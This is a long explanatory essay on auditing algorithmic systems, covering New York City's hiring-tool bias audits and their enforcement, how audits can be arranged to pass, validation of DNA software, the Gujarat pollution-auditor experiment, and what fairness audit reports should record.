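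The city's rules contain their own definition of the impact ratio, so the EEOC's withdrawal of the four-fifths rule doesn't end the duty to calculate the ratio.

### What the required figures can hide

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for tiny groups need care because a single selection can change them substantially. In another of the city's sample audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

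But a percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. In the "culture fit" sample, the auditor has to include a group of four people because it makes up 2.4% of the data, but in a dataset of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000. The employer still has to publish the excluded group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the ratio.

The median is a more serious problem because employers rarely advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.25, but the law doesn't require anyone to report it.

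Auditors may also pool data from several employers, even employers hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide large gaps at individual positions, as the pymetrics records showed.

When applicants' race or sex is missing from the data, auditors may not infer it, which rules out methods based on names and addresses. If there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data instead, but the department has set no standard for either statistical significance or test data. It is odd to forbid imperfect estimates of real applicants' race but allow invented applicants, who may not resemble the real ones at all.

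### What employers published

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues had to search employers', vendors' and auditors' websites. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the documents. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. They found reports for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

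| What the researchers found | Share of the 116 audits | What the city's rules say |
|---|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% | Allowed |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% | Impossible under the rules' definition |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% | Allowed if the employer publishes the number |
| Job not identifiable | 62% | Allowed |
| Date of first use not identifiable | 86% | Employers must publish the date |

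The 53% is less alarming than it looks because each audit contains many ratios. A full audit has 23, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Wright and colleagues in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8. If each of 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one low ratio, so the 53% and the 96% are compatible. Some of the low ratios probably come from chance in small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

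A ratio above 1 means the auditor didn't compare every group with the one selected most often, which can change the apparent result. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group, 50% of a second and 45% of a third. The third group's ratio should be 45/60 = 0.75, but an auditor who uses the second group for comparison will report 45/50 = 0.90. The auditor may have a sensible reason, such as a top group with only a few people in it, but should explain it.

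Some results also appeared under several employers' names. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue tools, probably based on the same analyses. The rules allow shared audits, but a reader could easily mistake the four reports for independent audits. The researchers found repeated results only in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group.

About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data. Besides the audits with random scores, the researchers found test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores and test data of this kind reveal little about how a tool treats real applicants.

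Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

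The audits were also hard to follow over time. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and others may have ignored the annual deadline. Employers and auditors often posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results unless someone had saved a copy.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

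Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The missing audit reports don't establish that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law.

An employer with no audit that the public can find might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. The audit might also exist but be hard to find, or the employer might have decided not to publish it. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because one gives the software's score more weight. An outsider can't see that weight, and employers don't have to publish their reasons for deciding that they are exempt. An outsider can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call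 "null compliance".

The 2% figure for the Fortune 500 has the same problem. Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry estimate that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but the law may not cover much of that software.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case, which could cost much more, so an employer might reasonably prefer to risk the fine.

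If employers with bad results publish less often, the public audits will make hiring tools look better than they are. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and half of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results and 5 with bad results publish, 20% of published audits will contain a low ratio, compared with 50% of all tools. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in New York, so the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found can't be applied to all hiring tools.

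### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools during the period. One reason may be that the complaints system didn't work. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Their account is more detailed than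 Hoodline's, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced the ones with repeated results.

The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

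The contrast between 1 and 17 is good evidence that the department's checks were weak. It doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company can have several violations and nobody has established that these were violations. The figures also exclude employers that published no audit, because the department took its 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and every company on those lists had published one.

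Wright and colleagues attribute the reliance on complaints partly to the law, which in their view gives the department no power to start its own investigations. But the law's text doesn't limit the city to acting on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff concluded that it allowed proactive enforcement.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to search proactively for other violations, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about resources is fair, but the lack of evidence is a poor defence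 because the department wasn't looking for violations and most test complaints were misrouted.

### What changed in 2026

The city has done more to strengthen the department than to change the law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees and hiring. The Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) announces an office to oversee the city's own use of AI. Neither measure changes what private employers have to do. Hoodline reports that a bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement.

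In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still linked to the original law, rule and guidance. It also listed the violations people could report and let them complain online. A legal briefing published that month by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the recent development employers should know about.

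The department itself has changed more. Its commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. A better-staffed department could check audits more carefully and look for missing ones, but it would still enforce the same narrow definition.

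### The case for the law

Local Law 144 gave the public a new collection of hiring audits. Gerchick and colleagues could compare them across tools, auditors and years, and they released the combined data. If the law hadn't required publication, outsiders would have had to rely on companies that volunteered their records, as pymetrics did.

The law's disclosure rules also helped expose its weaknesses. Outsiders could learn about the random scores and missing labels because employers must explain where test data came from and state how many people had no recorded race or sex. The same faults in a private audit might never have become public.

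The benefit to applicants, whom the law was meant to help, is much less clear than the benefit to researchers and regulators. An employer can satisfy the notice requirement with a general statement on its website and doesn't have to offer another way to apply. An applicant who finds the audit often can't tell which job it covers or how much of the data came from that employer. Applicants also can't compare the software with human recruiters, because employers don't have to publish selection rates for decisions made without it.

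There is no good evidence on whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think null compliance makes this impossible to determine. An audit can also create false confidence. When the law took effect, one news headline said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required.

### Faults in the law, its enforcement and the audits

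Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Better auditors alone would not be enough, because auditors cannot fix all of the problems themselves.

| Problem | Who could fix it | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Audits are hard to find, and new ones replace old ones | Lawmakers | A central public collection, permanent web addresses and a standard format that computers can read |
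| Audits cover only race and sex | Lawmakers | Add characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy |
| Pooled data and the median hide what one employer does | The department, through its rules | Explain how the data were combined and report results at realistic cutoffs |
| Many group labels are missing | The department and auditors | Report selection rates for unlabelled people and a range for each ratio |
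| Auditors declare a "pass" without a common standard | The department and auditors | Publish guidelines for reaching a verdict |
| Nobody reliably checks the audits | The department | Monitor employers, impose visible penalties and require them to register an audit before using a tool |

The other recommendations are to give auditors more access to the tools and to make employers disclose who reviewed the results and how they decide what to change. That disclosure would be especially useful in New York, where an employer can meet every requirement without acting on a bad result.

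Auditors are still responsible for their own work. The rules permitted test data but didn't require random scores. Auditors could also report results for each position, explain an unusual comparison group, or refuse to call a tool fair when most of the labels were missing. The department's guidance describes its requirements as a minimum.

Registration would make missing audits easier to spot, but an employer that considered itself exempt still wouldn't register. The city could close that gap by requiring a short statement from every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants. The employer would name the tool, state how much weight it gives the output and, if it has no audit, explain why it thinks it doesn't need one. The department could then check that explanation against how the employer hires.

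## How audits come to be arranged to pass, and what makes that harder

Even where a law requires an independent auditor, as New York City's does, the audited organization usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and agrees the audit's scope with them. Pymetrics, for example, paid the researchers who audited it. An auditor who reports bad news may lose that client and put off others. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, across all industries, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

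The organization being audited may also control what the public learns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Confidential contracts usually determine what outside evaluators may see and publish, and an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

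Large accountancy and consulting firms are moving into this work. *Algorithmic Auditing* (Goodman and Trehu, 2023) names KPMG and Deloitte among the firms marketing such audits. The EU's Digital Services Act has increased demand by requiring independent audits of the largest online platforms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warns that standardised methods, subcontracting and tight timelines could weaken these audits.

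Researchers use the term audit washing for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system. Nobody has to lie for this to happen.

### How a true report can mislead

Suppose an employer uses software to screen applicants for an office job and a warehouse job, and 200 Black and 200 white people apply for each. Over a year, the software recommends 42% of the Black applicants, 50% of the Asian applicants and 60% of the white applicants for the office job. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Any one of four changes to the audit would produce a pass.

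| What the auditor changes | What the auditor compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Office job, full year: 42% of Black and 60% of white applicants | 0.70, fail |
| Scope | Both jobs together: 51% and 60% | 0.85, pass |
| Time period | Office job, first six months: 52% and 60% | 0.87, pass |
| Comparison group | Office job, full year: 42% of Black and 50% of Asian applicants | 0.84, pass |
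| Standard | Office job, full year, with a rule that rates may differ by up to 20 percentage points | 18 points, pass |

Including the warehouse job makes the gap smaller because the software recommended 60% of both groups for it. Using only the first six months leaves out a later update, after which the software recommended 32% of Black applicants for the office job. Every figure in the table is correct, and an auditor could probably find a respectable reason for each choice.

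*One Model Many Scores* (2023) measured how much such choices can matter, using models that predicted public health coverage from US census data. It scored each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. The scores differed in how they grouped people by race, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they covered. On a scale from 0 (equal error rates) to 1, a model's highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 for 94.51% of the models.

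That figure probably exaggerates the problem for a typical audit. Some of the scores used the largest gap between any two racial groups, which a very small group can inflate. Still, with little extra work, an auditor can publish the result under every reasonable combination of choices, so that readers can see whether the pass depends on one of them.

### Arrangement, convenience or a bad standard

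A misleading pass doesn't prove that anyone intended to mislead. The auditor may have used whatever data were easiest to get, or followed a standard that didn't require the right test.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Someone arranged the pass | The auditor or auditee settled the scope after seeing the alternative results, drafts contain failures that the final report omits, and nearly every choice favours the auditee |
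| The auditor did what was easiest | The choices saved time or money, and some of them made the auditee look worse |
| The standard was badly written | Auditors with different clients left out the same test, and the wording of the standard allows it |

More than one explanation can be true, since an auditee may notice a gap in a standard and use it. Published reports seldom contain enough information to show which explanations apply. An investigator would need the contract, the earlier drafts and the date on which the auditor made each choice.

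### Five audits of DNA software

Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares such a mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if they didn't. An analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed. The creators of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases by March 2025.

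A US forensic laboratory must test the software before using it in casework. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests, which are meant to establish which kinds of sample the laboratory can analyse reliably. In at least two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory's own tests supported. Another court treated compliance with standards, including ASB's, as a reason to admit the evidence.

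In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five laboratory reports on STRmix with the standard ASB 018, treating the reported tests as audits. They listed every "shall" requirement in the standard and read each as generously as possible. On that reading, all five audits complied, but they fell well short of the standard's purpose.

| What ASB 018 requires or describes | Purpose | What the audits did |
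|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the settings that users enter | Find out how analysts' judgement affects the results | Two used the true number of contributors instead of analysts' estimates |
| "Address" accuracy and related measures | Compare performance with a limit set beforehand | They often set no explicit limit, and one described false negative rates of up to 16% as expected |
| Test samples like those in real cases | Cover what the laboratory will analyse | None stated the range of samples it planned to analyse |
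| Perform "sufficient" studies | Allow for random variation | None justified its sample sizes, and one tested precision on a single four-person sample |
| Determine the system's limitations | Tell staff and courts when not to rely on it | None used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample |

Giving the software the true number of contributors removes a common source of error from an audit. One New York City audit used analysts' estimates instead, and they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. In several of these cases, the software's results then wrongly suggested that someone who had contributed DNA had not.

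A laboratory can comply with ASB 018 without measuring how accurate its results are when the analyst enters the wrong number of contributors, though that accuracy could matter a great deal to a defendant. It can meet one requirement by testing accuracy with the correct number, and the other by entering wrong numbers in a separate exercise and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls.

The same New York audit claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory didn't test whether analysts could. An earlier report from that laboratory described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

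The evidence points mainly to convenience and a badly written standard. Laboratories in different states left out similar things, and three of the five audits came before the standard existed. Jin and colleagues attribute the similarities partly to a report template from STRmix's developers and to other guidelines. The developers also seem to have done some of the testing. In Colorado, the laboratory's quality director wrote that the company had submitted the audit's summary and data files. That is a reason to doubt the audit's independence, but it doesn't show that anyone fixed the result.

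The study has limits. Jin and colleagues expected about 100 such reports to exist but found only five in the public repository, and only one of those, from the Maryland State Police, claims to comply with ASB 018. Two of the study's authors often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of evidence. The study also doesn't show that any particular DNA result was wrong. Its case against the standard's wording is still convincing, because readers can check the wording themselves. A better standard would make each laboratory write down its intended range of samples and its acceptable error rates before testing, and would specify who must do each part of the work.

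### Changing who pays: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

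In 2009 and 2010, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator. Of 473 plants, 240 kept hiring their own auditors, and 233 chosen at random came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
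3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also did back-checks at plants that had hired their own auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

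| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: auditors' share minus back-checks' share | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures. At plants that hired their own auditors, 7% of the auditors' particulate readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the back-checks. Readings can cluster just under a limit for innocent reasons, because plants may clean up only as much as they have to, or the regulator may have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. In either case, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

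The new system, in which researchers assigned auditing firms to plants, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extremely high readings in the comparison group reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

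The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of those where it was more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty.

The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They introduced the main changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

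### How far this carries over to software

Of the findings from Gujarat's pollution audits, the one about who pays the auditor probably applies best to software audits. Software auditors depend on their clients much as the pollution auditors did, and there is no obvious reason they would respond differently to the same pressure.

Back-checks and pay for accuracy are harder to copy in audits of decision systems because they need a true value to check against. Unlike two people measuring the same chimney, two competent auditors of a hiring system may get different results because they chose different groups and error rates. It may also be unknown which rejected applicants would have done well. A regulator could still pay a second auditor to repeat the calculations or recheck a random sample of the decisions. But it would have to specify the measure, the groups and the period before tying pay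 to accuracy, or it would reward auditors for agreeing with each other.

Gujarat also had a standard report format and a set list of pollutants. Assigning software auditors at random would achieve much less if the company could still decide which features the audit covers. The supply of auditors also matters. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could do the same job, and more wanted to join the scheme than it needed. A software auditor may need weeks to understand a client's system, and for work like that Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time.

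Honest reports are likely to change behaviour only if someone acts on them. If a software regulator corrected auditors' incentives but imposed no penalties, it might get accurate reports of unfair systems while those systems stayed in use.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct way to deal with the conflict is to take the choice of auditor away from the auditee. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators and industry levies as possible sources of payment, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence. Insurers want to know the true risk of a payout, so they have good reason to hire strict auditors. But an applicant whom software wrongly rejects may never find out or sue, so an insurer could ignore that kind of harm. A regulator's fund would avoid this problem but may need to set fees above the market price. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly double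 the usual price.

An auditor can also register a plan before seeing any results, a practice from statistics that *Fairness Hacking* (2023) recommends. The plan would name the measure, groups, period and threshold, which makes it much harder to switch to a more flattering comparison later. The auditor loses some flexibility, and should report any unexpected problem but label it as unplanned. Registration offers little protection if the auditee has already run the numbers privately and steers the auditor towards a plan it knows will pass, so it is safer for the regulator to write the plan.

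Repeat checks cost money and give another set of people access to sensitive records. They also help less if the second reviewer is likely to miss the same things as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a formula from survey sampling to AI programs that work as auditors. If there are n reviewers and the correlation between their misses is ρ, they are worth

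n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are worth about 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than two. An auditor who runs several copies of the same AI model therefore gains less than the number of copies suggests.

Records that the auditee didn't select are better evidence than a sample it prepared. The auditor could draw cases at random from the complete decision log. For the largest online platforms, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data, although a platform may offer an alternative. Such access requires secure systems and careful handling of personal data.

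Even a genuine, unaltered record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a project that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have captured only part of each page. A digital signature on such a record would show that nobody had changed it, but would not reveal missing content. They recommend stating whether the collection finished, which population the records came from, and what the auditor left out and why.

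Publishing failures as well as passes stops an auditee from shopping for a good result. Suppose an unfair system has a 20% chance of passing any single audit. An auditee that commissions three independent audits has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of at least one pass, and it could publish only the passes. A public register, with each audit entered before it begins, would show which reports were missing. But organisations might commission fewer voluntary audits if they can't keep bad results private. Some details also have to stay confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

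Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose grading independence from 0 to 3. An organisation that reviews itself gets 0, and a separate team within the same reporting line gets 1. An outside firm that the auditee pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the auditee appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access. Two separate grades cover whether the auditor's technology shares components with the auditee's and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

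The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. An auditor whom a regulator appoints and pays would get 3 for control, but if they relied on logs that the auditee could have changed, the audit would get no more than 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scheme for AI systems that act with little supervision, and they consider a conventional audit sufficient for software that only scores applications for a human to decide. The grades for control and evidence would still be useful there. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a badly designed audit with a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance". Grading also takes extra work, and the grades could become a marketing badge.

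### Checking the system's answers independently

An auditee can also make a system look fair while an auditor is examining it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a defence in which the auditor collects test cases and their correct answers from an independent source and keeps them secret. If the system gets many more of these cases wrong than a competent system should, the auditor has reason to suspect that ordinary users get different answers.

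Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this defence fails if the auditee knows what the auditor will compare the answers with, so a public dataset isn't enough. The defence also works less well on difficult tasks, because even an honest auditee's system makes many mistakes and the auditor has to tolerate them. The researchers tested the defence in four settings with up to 5,000 cases. When the task was to tell whether someone in a photo was smiling, the unfairness that could escape detection fell to about zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three settings, some unfairness could still go undetected.

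Hiring and welfare decisions are probably closer to the difficult settings, since correct answers are scarce and people disagree about them. An auditor can ask a random sample of applicants what decisions they received and compare these with the answers the system gives during the audit. The auditor should repeat the comparison without warning, because an auditee can change its system after an audit ends.

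## What an audit report should record

An auditor can measure everything correctly and still publish a percentage that nobody can interpret. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, by Yash Vardhan Tomar, examines several such percentages and proposes nine things that every audit report should state. Tomar wrote the list for audits that choose between ways of repairing a model, so a report on a system already in use needs to state more than these nine things.

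### The study and its nine fields

Tomar simulated audits with US census records. The models predicted whether someone has a high income, has a job, has public health coverage or has recently moved house. For each task, Tomar trained a standard model and four alternatives, each with a different repair, then used a fixed rule to recommend one of the five. Tomar did this for 28 ways of dividing the records by year or state, five times each with different random choices, for a total of 560 runs across the four tasks. In every run, Tomar also hid the race and sex of some or all people from the repair methods and checked whether the recommendation changed.

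The nine fields answer three questions.

| Question | What the report should state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | 1. Every repair the auditor could have recommended | Taking a change in the list of options for a real effect |
| | 2. The rule for choosing, including the accuracy the auditor would give up and the tie-break | Accepting a recommendation without knowing the rule behind it |
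| | 3. Which repairs produce identical predictions | Taking a new name for a new model |
| What is that comparison worth? | 4. How often the result changes when the auditor reruns the audit with complete labels | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
| | 5. How many group labels are missing | Taking a claim about completeness on trust |
| | 6. Whether some groups lose more labels than others | Assuming that the missing labels are spread evenly |
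| Who bears the cost? | 7. Gaps for combinations of race and sex, next to the gaps for each alone | Missing a loss behind an improvement |
| | 8. Accuracy for the worst-off group, next to accuracy for everyone | Taking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
| | 9. Which group is worst off, and how often that changes between reruns | Assuming that it is always the same group |

New York City already requires some of this. Bias audits there must cover combinations of race and sex and count the people whose group is unknown. Tomar knows of no standard that requires the third, fourth or ninth field.

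### Why a rate needs a baseline

Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with different random choices, the recommendation changed in 53.8%. Some of the repairs performed so similarly that small changes in the data could alter which one came first. An official who saw only the 37.3% figure might blame missing labels for unreliability that also occurs without them.

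The two figures aren't quite comparable, because each rerun also drew a new sample of records, while the audits with hidden labels used the same records as the originals. Rerunning the audit on the same records would probably change fewer recommendations. We can safely conclude that hiding labels changed fewer recommendations than repeating the whole audit with a new sample. The changes between runs are still a problem for anyone who relies on a single run.

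With every label hidden, the figure rose to 60.2%, above the baseline. Two of the repairs then had no groups to work with and made the same predictions as the standard model, so the rule often picked between identical models by alphabetical order. Counting identical models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%.

A baseline also has to measure the same thing as the figure it is compared with. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions reviews existing claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, and chooses most of the claims it reviews using rules meant to find errors. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 contained an error, compared with 24% in a random sample that the department checks for its annual statistics. These rates don't show that the rules do worse than random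 selection, because the department counts any error of 10p or more in the random sample but looks for larger ones in its reviews. According to the department's own analysis, targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. The department also picks some claims for review at random, and publishing their error rate separately would give readers a fair comparison.

### Levelling down

One of the repairs, threshold optimisation, gives each group its own cutoff to equalise error rates. Tomar looked at every case in which it narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. In 94.2% of those cases the repair did harm, meaning that the gap between combinations of race and sex grew by at least one point or accuracy for the worst-off combination fell by at least half a point.

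Chance also produces a high figure. When Tomar compared pairs of standard models that differed only in their random choices, 55.0% of the apparent improvements came with apparent harm to a combination. Many combinations contain few people, so their accuracy fluctuates a lot.

A sensible auditor would also have rejected most of the cases behind the 94.2%. Under one of the study's rules, a repair is acceptable only if it lowers accuracy by no more than one percentage point, and 256 of the 15,147 cases met that condition. The repair did harm in 61.7% of those, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 70.1%. The interval includes the 55.0% baseline, so the study can't distinguish the acceptable versions of this repair from chance.

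The 94.2% does not appear to mean that the repair moved harm onto small groups, because accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination. The repair narrowed the gap in error rates between combinations by 8.7 points, but it made predictions worse for nearly everyone. Levelling down usually just fails to help the worse-off group, but here even the worst-off group lost accuracy.

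Suppose software separates honest claims from fraudulent ones well in group A and badly in group B. Changing the cutoff adds no information, so it can't make the software separate claims more accurately in group B. The only way to equalise both kinds of error, flagging honest claims and missing fraudulent ones, is to make more mistakes about group A.

The 13.3-point figure overstates the damage, because threshold optimisation aims for balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for people who have the property and people who don't. On that measure, the population lost 5.7 points and the worst-off combination lost 3.2. Tomar concludes that no single group bore the loss. This is probably right, although the hardest-hit combination lost 7.6 points more ordinary accuracy than the population did, compared with a difference of 5.6 points between reruns. On balanced accuracy, its extra loss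 was smaller than the difference between reruns.

The repair changed which combination was worst off in 73.4% of the cases where the worst-off combination lost accuracy, clearly above the baseline of 58.4% between reruns. An auditor who recommends a repair should therefore name the worst-off combination before and after it.

The simplest way to catch levelling down is to count each group's errors before and after a repair. If the invented welfare agency levelled down, the number of honest people wrongly flagged would rise by 62 in group A and stay at 18 in group B.

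### How far the study goes

Tomar simulated the missing labels. In some tests labels were missing at random, and in the others everyone outside the largest group was four times less likely to have one. Real applicants withhold their details for many other reasons. Tomar also used complete labels to measure the gaps and hid them only from the repair methods, so the study doesn't address the harder problem in New York, where auditors often don't know which group an applicant belongs to.

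Tomar acknowledges that nobody has tested the nine fields with the officials who would have to read them. This matters because a councillor may have little use for a list of repairs with identical predictions. The argument for baselines is sound without such a test, but the claim that this list helps readers is still a guess.

### What the nine fields leave out

The UK government has published an unusual amount about the software that screens requests for Universal Credit advances (early payments), which makes the software a good test. When the software flags a request, a caseworker decides whether to pay.

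A report should identify the version of the system and the period the audit covers. The Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model using requests from April 2024 to March 2025, found that it was working less well than expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it, without giving a date. In December 2025 the department published an official record of the model but withheld the version under an exemption in freedom of information law, so readers can't tell whether the assessment still describes the software in use.

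An audit report should also give counts alongside rates, since a 10% false positive rate could mean 18 people or 18,000. The Department for Work and Pensions told a parliamentary committee that over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model flagged, which saved less than £5 million. A reader would need to know how many legitimate requests the model delayed to weigh those results against the burden on honest claimants. Information on how often the department uses the model is withheld from the official record.

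The report should describe what happened to people and for how long, because the same error can take up one person's afternoon and leave another homeless. A flagged claimant gets no advance until a caseworker responds, and may have to find extra evidence. The National Audit Office points out that groups the model flags too often bear more of that burden. The median delay was one day, which is short, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. A week's wait could badly hurt someone who has asked for an advance to pay for food. Giving the delay for the slowest tenth of cases in each group would reveal such waits.

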